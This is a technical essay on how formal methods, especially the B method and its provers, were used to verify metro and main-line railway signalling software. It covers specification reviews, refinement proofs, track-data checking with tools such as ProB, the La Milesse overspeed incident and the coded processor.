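Specifications vary in how abstract they are. In the train-protection program that Lecomte and colleagues describe, the top-level specification states what must be true of the results and leaves some freedom in how the program reaches them. They wanted the specification to differ enough from the code that the proof wouldn't merely confirm a copy-and-paste. Yet four years later Lecomte concluded that the railway industry uses B mainly for programming, from low-level customer documents, and that the properties in the models are often low-level too. This assessment is fairly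 sobering because Abrial had warned developers not to confuse modelling with programming, and because it comes from a company that sells the method.

### Comparing a model with a document

A prover can show that a model is free of contradictions or that the code conforms to it, but it can't show that the model matches an English sentence, because the sentence has no mathematical meaning to compare. A second person could translate the sentence into logic and use a tool to compare the two translations. This would expose differences between them, but not a misunderstanding both translators shared, and the second translation would also need checking against the sentence. A program that reads English can assess whether the model is right, as a colleague can, but it can't prove it.

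An exercise set by Lecomte shows how much judgement it takes to write a specification. It uses the instructions for the Holy Hand Grenade in *Monty Python and the Holy Grail*: pull the pin, count to three, no more and no less, then throw. His formal safety property requires a throw within three instants after the pin is pulled. Throwing the grenade at once satisfies this property, although the instructions forbid stopping at two. He presumably left out "no less" on purpose, since only a late throw blows up the thrower. A reviewer has to know what grenades do to agree with him, because the instructions don't show that "no more" is the part that matters for safety.

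The same slides contain a real example, the rule an onboard computer uses to decide that a train has too much energy. In English, the rule is one long sentence with two alternatives. Either the train would exceed a speed restriction somewhere ahead, or it would still have energy left at the end of its authority to move. The second alternative refers to a pair of restrictions, one on each side of that end point. The B version fills a slide with small print and adds a third alternative for an authority that ends beyond the last restriction in its block, where no second restriction exists. It also includes a condition on the length of the train that is missing from the English.

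These additions may well be correct, and other passages of the specification may call for them. But a reviewer has to find them among dozens of nested brackets, notice that the sentence doesn't mention them, and decide whether they belong. Lecomte titles this example "Towards the limits".

The developers' main safeguard was cross-reading, in which people other than the model's author compare the model with the document. At Siemens, the reviewers and the safety team did this. Cross-reading gives several people a chance to notice an error in translating the document into the model. It protects less against a mistake in the document itself, because the author, the reviewers and the safety team all worked from it.

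Traceability makes cross-reading more systematic. Abrial recommends separating the requirements from the explanations and writing each requirement as a short, numbered statement in plain language. Developers can then record which part of the model fulfils each requirement, and anyone can look for requirements that no part fulfils. The explanations help newcomers, but only the numbered statements count in the later phases.

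This method finds written requirements that the model omits, but it can't find a requirement that nobody wrote down. Abrial recalls that a huge requirements document for an aircraft alarm system didn't rule out false alarms. When he asked about this, its writers answered that "of course everybody knows" the system shouldn't give any.

People who know the B method well regard this step as its weak point. Valancogne (2012), in *Conclusions on method B*, writes that the method's limitation lies mainly in translating the written specification into a formal one. Lecomte calls the work of verifying B models "(quite) unsatisfactory" in the same list where he reports no programming errors and no deaths since the 1990s. Both have spent much of their careers promoting B, so their criticism is stronger evidence than their praise.

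### Mistakes in the requirements

On Météor, RATP's own validation team examined the specifications while the supplier, Matra, was still developing the software. Boulanger and Gallardo report that the team raised 400 safety criticisms at the specification level.

Working from the documents, the team first wrote a critical analysis of each function and listed safety properties, some stated positively and others as situations that must never arise. For example, a train must never receive a target (the point it must not pass) that lies beyond another train. The team then built its own model of each safety-critical function in ASA+, a tool for simulating how a system behaves, and checked the properties on it. Because the team did not use the supplier's method or models, it had a fair chance of finding errors that the B developers would have carried over faithfully.

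The paper gives only the total, and a "criticism" could be anything from an ambiguous phrase to a design that would let two trains collide. The account also comes from RATP, which was arguing for its own approach to validation. But even if only one criticism in twenty concerned a real hazard, a flawless proof would have left 20 hazards in the code. The same team reported 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, far fewer than its criticisms of the specifications.

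At Roissy, the problems found during modelling came from the requirements adapted from the O'Hare shuttle. According to Abrial, the main difference between the two systems was that Roissy had substantial computers along the track, which drive the trains by sending them predefined speed programs. CLEARSY was writing the safety software for these computers, so the adapted requirements were weakest for the part of the system it was developing.

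Abrial doesn't describe the problems individually, but modelling in B tends to expose problems of this kind because the developer must state the type of every variable and the result of every operation. People can read a paragraph several times without noticing that it assumes equipment the new line doesn't have, but a developer can't turn it into an operation without asking what the equipment is.

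The model therefore served as a test of the requirements, but an expensive one that came when the documents were supposed to be finished. Railway engineers now try to run such tests earlier. *ERTMS L3 trackside with moving block Formalization* (Europe's Rail, 2026) describes a software prototype for checking the requirements of future European signalling early, on a model. The European railways have a similar difficulty to Roissy's, but on a larger scale, because they are replacing old national systems while adding moving block and automatic driving.

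## Refinement from specification to code, and its proof

The reviewed abstract model describes the railway with sets and relations, but the code can use only numbers, arrays and loops. Developers convert the model into code through stepwise refinement and prove each step.

### From a set of blocks to an array

The abstract model for Roissy holds the occupied blocks in a set. The code holds the same information in an array with one entry per block, TRUE for occupied and FALSE for free. *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* gives the two conditions that define the array:

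occupied_blocks_i ∈ t_block → BOOL

occupied_blocks = occupied_blocks_i⁻¹[{TRUE}]

The first line gives every block exactly one entry, and the second requires the set to consist of the blocks whose entry is TRUE. B users call the second condition the linking invariant, or gluing invariant, because it ties the two representations together. If a metro line has blocks 1, 2 and 3 and the array holds FALSE, TRUE, TRUE, the set is {2, 3}.

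Suppose an operation marks a block *b* as occupied. The abstract model adds *b* to the set, and the code changes one entry of the array:

occupied_blocks := occupied_blocks ∪ {b}

occupied_blocks_i(b) := TRUE

Let *O* be the set before the operation, *A* the array before it and *A′* the array after it. The developer must prove that if the linking invariant held before, it still holds once both versions have run:

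b ∈ t_block ∧ O = A⁻¹[{TRUE}] ⇒ O ∪ {b} = A′⁻¹[{TRUE}]

Two sets are equal if they have the same members, so to prove the last equation it is enough to show that any block *x* belongs to both sides or to neither.

- If *x* is *b*, it belongs to the left side because the operation has just added it. It belongs to the right side because the code has just set *A′*(*b*) to TRUE.
- If *x* is any other block, the code left its entry alone, so *A′*(*x*) = *A*(*x*). Block *x* therefore belongs to the right side exactly when *A*(*x*) is TRUE. By the linking invariant, that is exactly when *x* was already in *O*. Adding *b* to *O* makes no difference to *x*, so the left side gives the same answer.

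That completes the proof, which needs two cases however long the line is, even though the blocks on a 100-block line can be free or occupied in about 10³⁰ combinations. If the programmer had changed the entry for the next block by mistake, the proof would fail in the case where *x* is *b* whenever *b* had been free.

The other operations need similar proofs. *Return of Experience on Automating Refinement in B* (Lecomte, 2014) works through the starting state of a small example of the same kind, where the set starts empty, so every entry of the array must start as FALSE. For an operation that reads the state of a block, the developer must prove that both versions return the same answer.

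### The general condition

Let *a* stand for the variables of the abstract model and *c* for those of the refined one. *I* is the abstract model's invariant and *J* the linking invariant. *P* is the operation's precondition, which other code must respect when calling it. *S*(*a*, *i*, *a′*, *o*) means that the abstract operation, given input *i*, may change *a* to *a′* and return output *o*. *T* means the same for the refined operation. The refinement is correct if

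I(a) ∧ J(a, c) ∧ P(a, i) ∧ T(c, i, c′, o) ⇒ ∃a′ · (S(a, i, a′, o) ∧ J(a′, c′))

Suppose the two models are in matching states and the call satisfies the precondition. Then for anything the refined operation may do, the abstract operation must be able to return the same output and leave the models in matching states again. The refined operation must also finish without an error. To show that a loop finishes, the developer names a whole-number quantity that never goes below zero and proves that every pass makes it smaller.

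The condition requires only that some suitable *a′* exists, because a specification may leave a choice open. *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems* (Dehbonei and Mejia, 1994) gives the example of a service that performs two actions in an unspecified order, so the refinement may pick either order. In the block example there is no choice, so the condition reduces to the equation proved above.

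The code therefore need not do everything the specification allows, but it must not do anything else. If a specification allows a routine to return either TRUE or FALSE, a routine that always returns FALSE is a correct refinement, even if it is useless.

The refined model may also keep less information than the abstract one. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) uses the example of a system that stores numbers and returns the largest. The abstract model can hold the whole set of numbers while the code holds only the maximum. The linking invariant states that the code's number is the maximum of the set, and when a new number arrives, the code only has to compare it with the stored maximum.

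If a second model correctly refines the first and a third correctly refines the second, the third also refines the first, so developers can take several small steps that are easier to prove. Because the models match at the start and every operation keeps them matching, they still match after the roughly 250,000 cycles that a program with a 350-millisecond cycle runs in a day.

### Météor's 27,800 obligations

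For line 14, Pelhate counts 115,000 lines of B in 1,150 components, 86,000 lines of Ada (the programming language of the finished code) and 27,800 proof obligations. Boulanger and Gallardo give 150,000 lines of Ada, but their figure includes the data that describe the line. According to Dollé, 6,200 of the obligations came from the abstract model and 21,600, or 78%, from the concrete one, so most of them concerned the conversion into code.

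The automatic prover proved 81% of the obligations, and 92% after customisation. Engineers proved the remaining 2,254 interactively.

Many obligations are as simple as the one about marking a block, but an automatic prover can easily fail to find their proofs. The tool gives each obligation every possibly relevant fact as a hypothesis. Lecomte (2018), in *The Atelier B Proof System and Its Improvements*, warns that there may be thousands of these hypotheses and that most of them don't help. The prover therefore works at four levels of effort, called forces 0 to 3. Higher forces derive more consequences from the hypotheses, but from force 1 upward the prover may run forever.

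Lecomte demonstrates this on a small component with 30 obligations. Force 0 proves 24 of them, force 2 proves four more, and forces 1 and 3 add none. An engineer then opens one of the last two and starts the prover, which splits the problem according to whether a certain resource is available. The engineer passes what remains to a second prover, with only the hypotheses that share a symbol with the goal or state the types of variables. This proves the obligation, and the same saved commands also prove the other one. Saving them is even more useful when the model changes, because engineers can replay the old proofs instead of finding them again.

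Lecomte and colleagues give three reasons why the prover may fail to prove an obligation: the obligation is true but the prover doesn't find the proof, the prover lacks a necessary mathematical rule, or the developer made a mistake. Developers look for mistakes first, because a false statement cannot be proved. They can often find one by reading the obligation, though some mistakes become apparent only partway through an interactive proof.

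For this reason, developers treated a difficult proof as a warning about the model. Dehbonei and Mejia, who worked for the supplier GEC-Alsthom, considered any unprovable obligation a sign of a potential error. Lecomte recommends using the share of proved obligations as an indicator of quality. Even when the model is correct, a proof may be hard because one operation does too much. Dividing that operation among several modules makes each proof simpler.

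A high share of automatic proofs is weak evidence of a good specification, because proofs are also easy when the specification just describes the procedure that the code will follow. This may partly explain why the prover automatically proved 97% of the obligations at Roissy, where the specification resembled a program, but 83% of the 23,000 in a later train-protection program, whose specification left more freedom in the implementation. The two programs also did different jobs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

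### Rules that engineers added to the prover

No algorithm can decide every statement in B's mathematical language. Atelier B therefore lets users add rules, which the prover applies wherever their pattern fits. This is convenient, but one false rule can make the prover accept many false obligations.

Suppose an engineer adds a rule that lets the prover replace (x / y) × y by x. The rule is true of ordinary fractions, but division in B drops the remainder, so 7 / 2 is 3 and (7 / 2) × 2 is 6. With this rule, the prover might accept a braking calculation that rounds in the dangerous direction. The rule would be correct if it required y to divide x exactly, but such a condition is easy to forget.

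Météor needed 1,400 added rules and Roissy only 290. Lecomte attributes the drop to additions to the prover's own database, which by then covered this kind of software. The number rose to 1,800 when CLEARSY used B for a different kind of program, verification tools.

At Roissy, a separate prover that works by another method validated 243 of the 290 rules, and engineers validated 27 semi-automatically and 20 by hand. For a rule that no tool can prove, Lecomte and colleagues describe a procedure in which the user writes a proof in ordinary language and a third party checks it. Their later train-protection program had 3,000 added rules, 15% of which needed human proof. The correctness of that program therefore depends partly on people checking about 450 proofs written by other people. Formal proof is supposed to replace this kind of checking, but a short mathematical rule is much easier to review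 than a program.

### Automatic refinement at Roissy

Turning a set into an array of Boolean values follows the same pattern every time, so Siemens's refinement tool can do it automatically. The tool first chooses a concrete form for each variable, usually according to its type, and writes the linking invariant. It then rewrites the operations to use the new forms. For example, a union of two sets becomes a loop that goes through the blocks one at a time. The tool repeats these steps until a translator can turn all the remaining constructs into code. If none of its rules fits, the tool stops, and an engineer has to add or change a rule.

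At Roissy, the tool wrote 118,000 of the 184,000 lines of B, or 64%. The developers accepted code that was about 10% less efficient in return for much cheaper development. The tool's output is also bulky because, as Lecomte explains, the tool adds a layer of modules at each step and repeats similar code where a person would share it.

Nobody proved the refinement tool itself correct. Lecomte describes its successor, BART, which CLEARSY developed with Siemens's agreement and tested in the ordinary way. If BART produces a wrong refinement, the proof obligations for that refinement should be unprovable, so he calls the prover "our safety belt". Developers can therefore use a generator they don't fully trust, as long as they trust the prover.

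The proofs at Roissy break down as follows:

| How the obligation was proved | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prover at force 0 | 38,800 | 89% |
| Prover at force 1 | 1,400 | 3% |
| 61 reusable proof scripts | 2,000 | 5% |
| Interactive proof | 1,400 | 3% |
| Total | 43,600 | 100% |

The first three rows make up the 97% that the developers count as automatic. People wrote the 61 scripts, but each script then proved about 33 obligations without further help. The 1,400 interactive proofs took only 745 separate demonstrations, since some demonstrations worked for more than one obligation. The 97% describes an earlier version of the software, since the finished version was larger. CLEARSY counts 62,056 proofs for the trackside units that drive the trains and 12,811 for the alarm unit.

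Canarsie had about 82,500 proof obligations. Lecomte says that most came from the abstract model and takes this as evidence that automatic refinement is effective, but Dollé's figures support this only weakly. The abstract model accounted for 38,500 obligations, or 47%, compared with 22% on Météor. But the concrete model's obligations also doubled, from 21,600 on Météor to 44,000, and their share fell only because the abstract model produced six times as many as on Météor. The number of obligations per line is better evidence. The tool generated 110,000 lines of Canarsie's concrete model, which gave rise to 25,000 obligations, while the 38,000 handwritten lines gave rise to 19,000. The generated code therefore produced less than half as many obligations per line.

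### What a completed proof establishes

Once the developers have proved every obligation, every output is one that the abstract model allows, every invariant holds between calls, and every call finishes. This is true for all inputs, any order of calls and any number of cycles, provided that the software starts in its initial state and each call respects the operation's preconditions.

The guarantee holds only if the track data has the properties that the model states as facts about its constants, and if handwritten routines satisfy their contracts. Atelier B can also generate obligations to show that no number becomes too large for the computer to store, but Lecomte lists them as an option, so somebody has to switch them on. The guarantee extends only as far as the last B model, so the translator and the processor that runs the result need their own safeguards. Lecomte and colleagues stress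 that software can't reach SIL 4 by itself, even if it was developed with B.

The proof is also only as reliable as the program that checks it. Atelier B's developers did not use formal methods to build its prover. Instead, experts reviewed the prover's reasoning engine and core rules. Railway certification doesn't require more, because assessors evaluate the proof process, not the tool.

Some researchers wanted stronger grounds for trust. *Why Would You Trust B?* (2009) describes encoding B's logic in Coq, a general-purpose program for checking mathematical proofs, and using the encoding to check the theory behind B and to build B tools. *Yet Another Deep Embedding of B* (2009) mentions an earlier encoding used to validate the base rules of Atelier B's prover. Such work makes a flaw in the logic unlikely. A programming error in the tool that generates the proof obligations is harder to exclude,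 because the prover cannot fail on an obligation that was never generated.

### SACEM: proving code that already existed

The SACEM engineers respecified the code in B after their first round of proofs. Dehbonei and Mejia report that the certification authorities had asked for a further check of the conditions used in those proofs. The new specification led to conditions that were "more adequate and more complete". RATP's later accounts say the specification was in Z, an earlier notation that Abrial also initiated, but Dehbonei and Mejia are more likely to be right because their employer was the lead contractor.

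RATP staff count the errors differently. Dmitrieva reports 10 unsafe bugs that the test-based process had missed. Blanc and Ordioni (2019), in *HLL Tutorial by RATP*, report more than 10 unsafe scenarios, all corrected before the line entered service. Pelhate counts about 20 design or coding errors. These figures are compatible if about half of Pelhate's errors could have endangered a train, but none of the three explains how they counted.

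Tests on the actual line did reveal unsafe behaviour, according to Bonvoisin, but this was after the official validation had ended, and it raised doubts about validation based on tests. He adds that nobody had detected any unsafe behaviour in 26 years of operation. The errors that proof found are stronger evidence for it than this clean record, because they show what a thorough conventional process had left in the code. We can't tell from the record how much is due to proof and how much to the tests and reviews.

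### Prover Certifier and PERF

RATP returned to proving finished code in the 2000s, when it could no longer require B. It commissioned a set of proof tools called Prover Certifier from Prover Technology. RATP gave the tools to the supplier Ansaldo for the zone controller of line 3, and to Thales for interlockings, the systems that set switches and signals, on lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. The suppliers could use the tools without changing how they developed their software.

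From 2010, RATP also did such proofs itself, using a method called PERF ("Proof Executed over a Retro-engineered Formal model"). A translator converts the supplier's code into HLL, a language that treats each variable as a stream of values, one per cycle. Engineers write the safety properties and any assumptions about the railway in the same language. Another program breaks everything into single bits, and a solver then searches for a combination of bits that violates a property.

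The solver uses induction over cycles. Blanc and Ordioni illustrate this with a counter that goes from 0 up to 10 and then returns to 0. To prove that the counter never exceeds 10, the solver checks that the counter starts at or below 10, and that if it is at or below 10 in one cycle, it will be in the next. Both are true because the counter starts at 0 and adds 1 only when it is below 10.

This argument cannot prove some true properties. The same counter never reaches 12, but assuming that it is not at 12 still allows it to be at 11, and from 11 it would go to 12. The proof therefore fails, even though the counter can never reach 11. An engineer can help by first proving that the counter stays at or below 10. Alternatively, the solver can assume the property for two cycles in a row, which rules out 11 here because no value of the counter leads to it. RATP's tools use this extension, called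 k-induction.

The solver may therefore prove the property, find a sequence of events that violates it, or leave the question undecided until an engineer adds an intermediate property. A violating sequence is particularly useful to an assessor, who can use it to show the supplier exactly how the software goes wrong.

RATP supplemented expert review of these tools with other checks. Dmitrieva describes two separate translators and two separate programs for the breakdown into bits, and a proof that the two resulting versions of the software behave identically. The solver also logs each proof, and an independent program checks the log, so a mistake in the solver's search would go undetected only if the checker missed it too.

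Engineers still have to choose the right property. In one of Dmitrieva's examples, a switch must not move as a train approaches. The first version of the property forbids any command to the switch while a train occupies the zone in front of the signal. The revised version applies only if the signal is also green or a timer is still running, presumably because a train waiting at a red signal would otherwise prevent the interlocking from setting its route. The revised version is more practical, but it relies on a more complex description of the signal's surroundings.

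An example from line 13 shows how easily a proof can follow the code instead of the requirement. The written requirement sets the train's required direction at start-up to "cab A leading", but the code starts with cab B leading. The engineer noted the contradiction in a comment and then gave the property the code's value, so the proof could no longer detect the difference. The engineer had already found it while writing the requirement in machine-checkable form.

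PERF normally proves less than a complete B development, because it covers only the properties that the engineers list, while refinement in B covers everything the abstract model specifies. But PERF works on code in several languages from suppliers who never planned for proof, including a main-line control program of about 150,000 lines of handwritten Ada. It may soon be usable on B software too. *B-PERFect* proposes translating B models into HLL, which would give RATP a second proof independent of the supplier's.

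Bonvoisin claims that every use of PERF has revealed unsafe bugs that validation had missed. He also reports that replacing validation tests with proof cut the total validation work by roughly 25%. The first use on a product costs about as much as conventional validation because RATP has to adapt its tools to the supplier's way of working. The savings come later, when the supplier changes the software and RATP can rerun the proofs. RATP has published no breakdown of the 25%, and Bonvoisin does not list the bugs. Both claims are believable after SACEM, but they come from an organisation assessing its own method.

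The most ambitious properties remained difficult to prove. In a research project with CLEARSY, Blanc and Ordioni tried to prove that the software that locates trains never loses one. The software receives only messages and detector readings, so proving a property about real trains requires a model of how they move. Their model of the software took 2,805 lines, and their model of the trains took another 1,640. In the train model, they assumed, among other things, that trains don't run backwards and that none is short enough to disappear in a gap between detectors. In 2019 they were still working on the proof.

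## Tests, track data and hardware faults

Completed proofs show that the concrete model agrees with the abstract one, but they don't cover the whole path from the written requirements to a running computer. Dollé (2007), in *Le CBTC*, lists the check that Siemens uses at each step:

| Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|
| The abstract model differs from the written specification | Cross-reading and functional tests |
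| The concrete model differs from the abstract model | Proof |
| The Ada code differs from the concrete model | Two independent translators |
| The computer's execution differs from the Ada code | Coded processor, while the train runs |

The description of the line needs separate checks, because the proofs simply assume that it has certain properties.

### Which tests proof replaced

A unit test runs one routine by itself and compares the result with the detailed design. Siemens replaced its unit tests with proof because proof makes this comparison for every possible input. Proof also replaced some integration tests, which run several routines together, because developers must prove that each call meets the conditions of the routine it calls. According to Boulanger and Gallardo, functional tests were the only kind that remained in Matra's process on Météor.

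A functional test runs the whole program and compares its behaviour with the written specification. Siemens's testers always work from the specification, not the B model, because a test based on the model would repeat any misreading by the model's author. In the Roissy example, the proof missed the missing "down" table when the property also omitted it, but a tester who simulated a train entering block 3 would have seen that the software still treated the block as free.

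Tests also have to cover timing, because B has no direct way to state a deadline. Developers can count cycles instead, but this works only if the hardware starts each cycle on schedule. With a 350-millisecond cycle, for example, three cycles should take about one second. The handwritten input and output routines also need tests, because they have no concrete B model.

### Two accounts of Météor

Matra reported that no test after the proofs had found a bug in the software it developed with the B method. Claude Hennebert, an RATP manager quoted by Dollé, called the software almost perfect at the first attempt. Boulanger and Gallardo, who describe RATP's own validation, count 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software.

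RATP's team tested one safety function at a time. It built simulation models from the specifications and used them to help choose the tests and to judge the results, cycle by cycle. It ran the tests on a bench that connected the line's actual equipment to a simulator of its surroundings. The team produced 23 models and 30 books of tests, and ran more than 5,000 tests. To check some properties, it compared the positions of the simulated trains with the software's map of the track, which a proof about the software alone can't do.

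Timing may explain part of the difference between the two accounts. Matra's claim covers the period after the proofs were complete, whereas RATP's team worked during development and in parallel with Matra's validation. The team found 110 anomalies across three versions of three applications, or about 12 per version of each application. A program can run on a test bench before its proofs are finished, so RATP may have found some errors that the proofs would have revealed later.

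The two organisations may also have counted different things. RATP's figure covers all the safety-critical software, including handwritten parts outside B. If a test failed because the specification was wrong, RATP could reasonably record an anomaly in the software while Matra recorded no bug, since the code did what the specification required. RATP listed its 400 criticisms of the specifications separately, but a specification error can easily go unnoticed until somebody runs the program.

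Both accounts can therefore be true, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this because RATP doesn't break down the 110 anomalies by cause, severity or version. Boulanger and Gallardo write that Matra corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before releasing the last version, which suggests that some of the 110 were dangerous and others were not. A single coding error in fully proved software would contradict Matra's account, but a specification error wouldn't, even though it could be just as dangerous to passengers. Matra's record is good evidence that proof removes coding errors, but it doesn't justify skipping functional tests. RATP ran thousands of them even though it had demanded the proofs.

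### Configuration data

The programs on a metro line combine generic code, which is the same everywhere, with configuration data that describe a particular stretch of track, including the order of its blocks and the positions of its switches. A supplier can therefore prove the code once and use it on many lines, but the proof is valid on each line only if the data have the properties assumed in the proof.

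Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues, in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, give an example from the metro in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The model assumes that a table assigns each switch in a sector exactly one default state. One sector has switches numbered 0 to 10, and the possible states are 0, 1 and 2. The table puts switches 3 and 7 in state 1 and all the others in state 0. For this sector the assumption becomes:

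(0..10 × {0}) <+ {3 ↦ 1, 7 ↦ 1} ∈ 0..10 → 0..2

The symbol <+ means that the pairs on its right replace the corresponding pairs on its left. The statement is true because each of the 11 switches has one state, which is always between 0 and 2. If the table had no entry for switch 8, the statement would be false, and the proved code might look up a state that doesn't exist.

On Météor, Matra kept the description of the track and trains in a single database and used a tool to generate each computer's data from it. RATP checked the data with a tool that reversed the process, reconstructing the original description from a computer's data and comparing it with the database. If the generator had swapped the lengths of two blocks, for instance, the reconstructed lengths would not have matched. According to Boulanger and Gallardo, this check alone revealed "a great many errors".

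A second part of the tool checked safety properties of the data case by case. For example, it checked that the track circuits formed an unbroken chain and that each route agreed with the positions of its switches (Boulanger's slides, *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software*). Boulanger and Gallardo report that the tool found real problems but also flagged some acceptable track layouts that nobody had planned for. The data were correct in those cases, but the rule was too strict.

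Reversing the process reveals mistakes in generating the data, but not mistakes in the database. If someone has entered 150 metres for a 140-metre block, the reconstruction will return 150 metres and the comparison will succeed.

### San Juan: from a month to a minute

The proofs for the San Juan line, which has 16 stations on 17.2 km of track, relied on about 300 assumptions about the data. Siemens checked these against data taken from the finished Ada program, so the check also covered mistakes made while writing the data into the code. It first tried to prove the assumptions with Atelier B, which works by rewriting formulas. Many of its rules copy parts of a formula, and with tables of thousands of entries, the copies filled the computer's memory. Atelier B failed on about 80 assumptions, and engineers spent about a person-month checking these by hand, partly with huge spreadsheets on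 paper.

In July 2008 Siemens sent the models to researchers at the University of Düsseldorf, who had developed ProB, a tool that can calculate whether a formula is true for given values. Checking fixed data requires only this kind of calculation. The researchers first had to write a new parser and develop a new way to store large tables. ProB then found one error in the simpler of two models and four in the harder one.

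When ProB reported errors in the data, the researchers initially suspected a bug in ProB, because Siemens had not told them that the data contained any. But these were exactly the errors that Siemens's engineers had found by hand. For example, one table classed track circuit 19 as a circuit with a switch, although no switch listed it among its circuits. Checking the harder model took 17 minutes at first and less than one minute with later versions of ProB on a newer laptop.

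This was a fair blind test, but five errors are a small sample, and both methods could have missed others. In later projects, the manual method did miss errors. For Paris line 1, ProB checked 2,024 formulas in under five minutes and found 12 problems, which Siemens corrected before delivery. For line 4 in São Paulo, ProB checked an important property that neither Atelier B nor people had been able to check, and it found errors that Siemens's existing process had missed. The researchers received the line 4 models in March 2010, and the line opened in May.

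A data check is only as reliable as the tool that performs it, and nobody had proved ProB correct. Its developers used redundancy and tests instead. ProB evaluates each formula with two routines, one that checks whether it is true and one that checks whether it is false, and accepts the formula only if the first succeeds and the second fails. The developers also had ProB search for counterexamples to more than 500 mathematical laws. This exposed two bugs in the Prolog system that runs ProB, one of which sometimes turned a set containing the empty set into the empty set. Both bugs were outside ProB's source code, so a proof of that code would have missed them.

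### OVADO

RATP wrote separate data-checking tools for SACEM and Météor, and later found them very hard to maintain. Bonvoisin reports that RATP therefore redesigned a tool called OVADO in 2009 to work for any line. Engineers write the safety properties in B, leaving out how a particular supplier stores its data. They also describe in B how the supplier should convert the original data, which may be in spreadsheets, into the binary data on board. OVADO then checks the properties and the conversion. By 2016 RATP had used it on lines 1, 3, 5 and 9.

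RATP also used OVADO to check Siemens's results independently. Different teams wrote OVADO's original calculation engine and ProB, in different programming languages, so the two tools were unlikely to share a programming error. Leuschel and colleagues compared them on one test model and got the same result from both.

Such tools have since become ordinary products. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes CLEARSY's Data Solver, which uses ProB for its calculations and is certified for use on software up to SIL 4. Engineers write the rules for the data once and apply them to every new line, so repeating the checks takes little work. CLEARSY now also uses a language model to draft some of the rules. Metros have checked data this way for years, but the practice is recent on main lines with the European Train Control System (ETCS).

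### The wrong speed at La Milesse

On 22 December 2019 a high-speed train from Paris to Rennes changed tracks at La Milesse at 165 km/h, over switches built for 100 km/h. The jolt threw the barman off balance, but nobody was hurt and the train was undamaged. The driver had followed the display in his cab, which showed a limit of 170 km/h.

The French office for investigating land transport accidents describes the cause in BEA-TT's *Rapport d'enquête technique sur la survitesse d'un TGV à La Milesse (72)* (2021). An employee of the supplier, Hitachi Rail STS, had copied speeds from paper plans into a file for the radio block centres, the main-line counterparts of zone controllers. The work took a month, at eight hours a day. For these switches the employee typed 170, the usual limit for changing tracks on French high-speed lines. The error then passed every later check:

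| Check | Compared with | Why it missed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Two people read the typed file | Paper plans | Both overlooked it |
| A subcontractor checked the generated configuration twice | Typed file | Both contained 170 |
| A program checked all the speeds in the generated code | Configuration from the previous check | Both contained 170 |
| Engineers tested the radio block centre on a simulator | Stored value | They checked that it sent the value at the right moment, not that the value was right |

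Only the first check used the plans. One of its two readers told the investigators that he had expected later tests to catch anything he missed. On this radio block centre, the first reader found 23 errors and the second found another 10. If each caught the same share of the errors still present, about eight would have remained. After the incident, Hitachi rechecked all the parameters that the simulator tests had not validated and found no other errors, so this estimate was probably too high. But finding ten more errors after a complete first reading should have been a warning.

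There were other chances to find the mistake. The same employee had typed 170 for two other unusual crossings, with limits of 100 and 80 km/h, and a reader had corrected both but had not told the colleagues checking La Milesse. In April 2017 a test train was due to run over the switches, but it took another route and the test reports did not mention the change. An independent assessor, CERTIFER, had judged that the process met SIL 4 requirements. BEA-TT disagreed, because nobody had validated the speeds against the plans.

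BEA-TT recommended that Hitachi study using formal methods to demonstrate the safety of its signalling, and invited other suppliers to do the same. Formal methods would not necessarily have caught this error. A rule that only checked for plausible speeds would have accepted 170. A rule that compared the speed with the type of switch would have rejected it, if the type was recorded correctly. An exact comparison with the typed file, even a mathematical one, would have missed the error, as the automated check did.

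BEA-TT also addressed the mistake more directly, recommending that Hitachi prevent an error in one check from spreading to the next. Hitachi had already changed its procedure so that the second check of speeds must use the original documents. EPSF, the French rail safety authority, tracks these recommendations in its *Suivi des actions mises en œuvre par les acteurs du système ferroviaire*. At the end of 2025, all four recommendations from La Milesse were still open, and EPSF had received no news of progress since October 2021.

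### The coded processor

A computer can produce wrong results even when its code and data are correct. Electrical interference may change a number in memory, or there may be a bug in the compiler that turns Ada into machine instructions. Engineers developed the coded processor for SACEM in the 1980s to detect such errors while the train runs.

The processor stores each vital variable as two numbers, the value itself and a control number. Dollé gives the formula:

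control = −(2ᵏ × value mod A) + B + D

Here "mod A" means the remainder after division by A. B is a signature that depends on the variable and the operations that produced it, and D changes with every cycle. So 2ᵏ × value + control leaves the same remainder as B + D when divided by A.

This small example uses A = 97 and 2ᵏ = 128, and leaves out D. Let *x* be 5 with signature 11, and *y* be 7 with signature 25. Since 128 × 5 leaves a remainder of 58 when divided by 97, the control number of *x* is −58 + 11 = −47. Since 128 × 7 leaves 23, the control number of *y* is −23 + 25 = 2.

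To add *x* and *y*, the computer adds the values and, separately, the control numbers. This gives the value 12 and the control number −45. The check calculates 128 × 12 − 45 = 1,491, which leaves the remainder 36 when divided by 97. That is the sum of the two signatures, 11 + 25. Errors usually give a different remainder:

| Event | Value | Control number | Remainder | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
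| Correct addition | 12 | −45 | 36 | no error |
| Interference changes the value to 13 | 13 | −45 | 67 | yes |
| A compiler bug adds *x* to itself | 10 | −94 | 22 | yes |
| Interference changes the value to 109 | 109 | −45 | 36 | no |

In the third row, the computer added correctly but used the wrong variable. The signature shows this because it depends on which variables went into the result. The last error goes undetected because 109 differs from 12 by exactly 97. With A = 97, about one random error in 97 would escape. Siemens uses an A of about 10¹⁴, so the chance of missing a random error is about one in 10¹⁴. A 350-millisecond cycle gives about 10,000 checks an hour. Even if every cycle contained an error, the chance of missing one would be about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, below the limit of 10⁻⁹.

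The term D detects old data. If the computer fails to update a variable, the variable's control number still contains the D from an earlier cycle, so the remainder is wrong.

The correct remainder, 36, doesn't depend on the values 5 and 7, so a separate program can work it out in advance by analysing the source code. At the end of each cycle, a dedicated hardware device compares the expected signatures with the actual ones. If they differ, it sets all outputs to their restrictive state, which for a train generally means braking.

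This arrangement lets Siemens use an ordinary Pentium processor, a commercial operating system and a compiler without a safety certificate. But it relies on the compiler and the analysis program not having the same bug. Dollé justifies this assumption by noting that the compiler is a commercial product, while the analysis program was written specifically for the coded processor.

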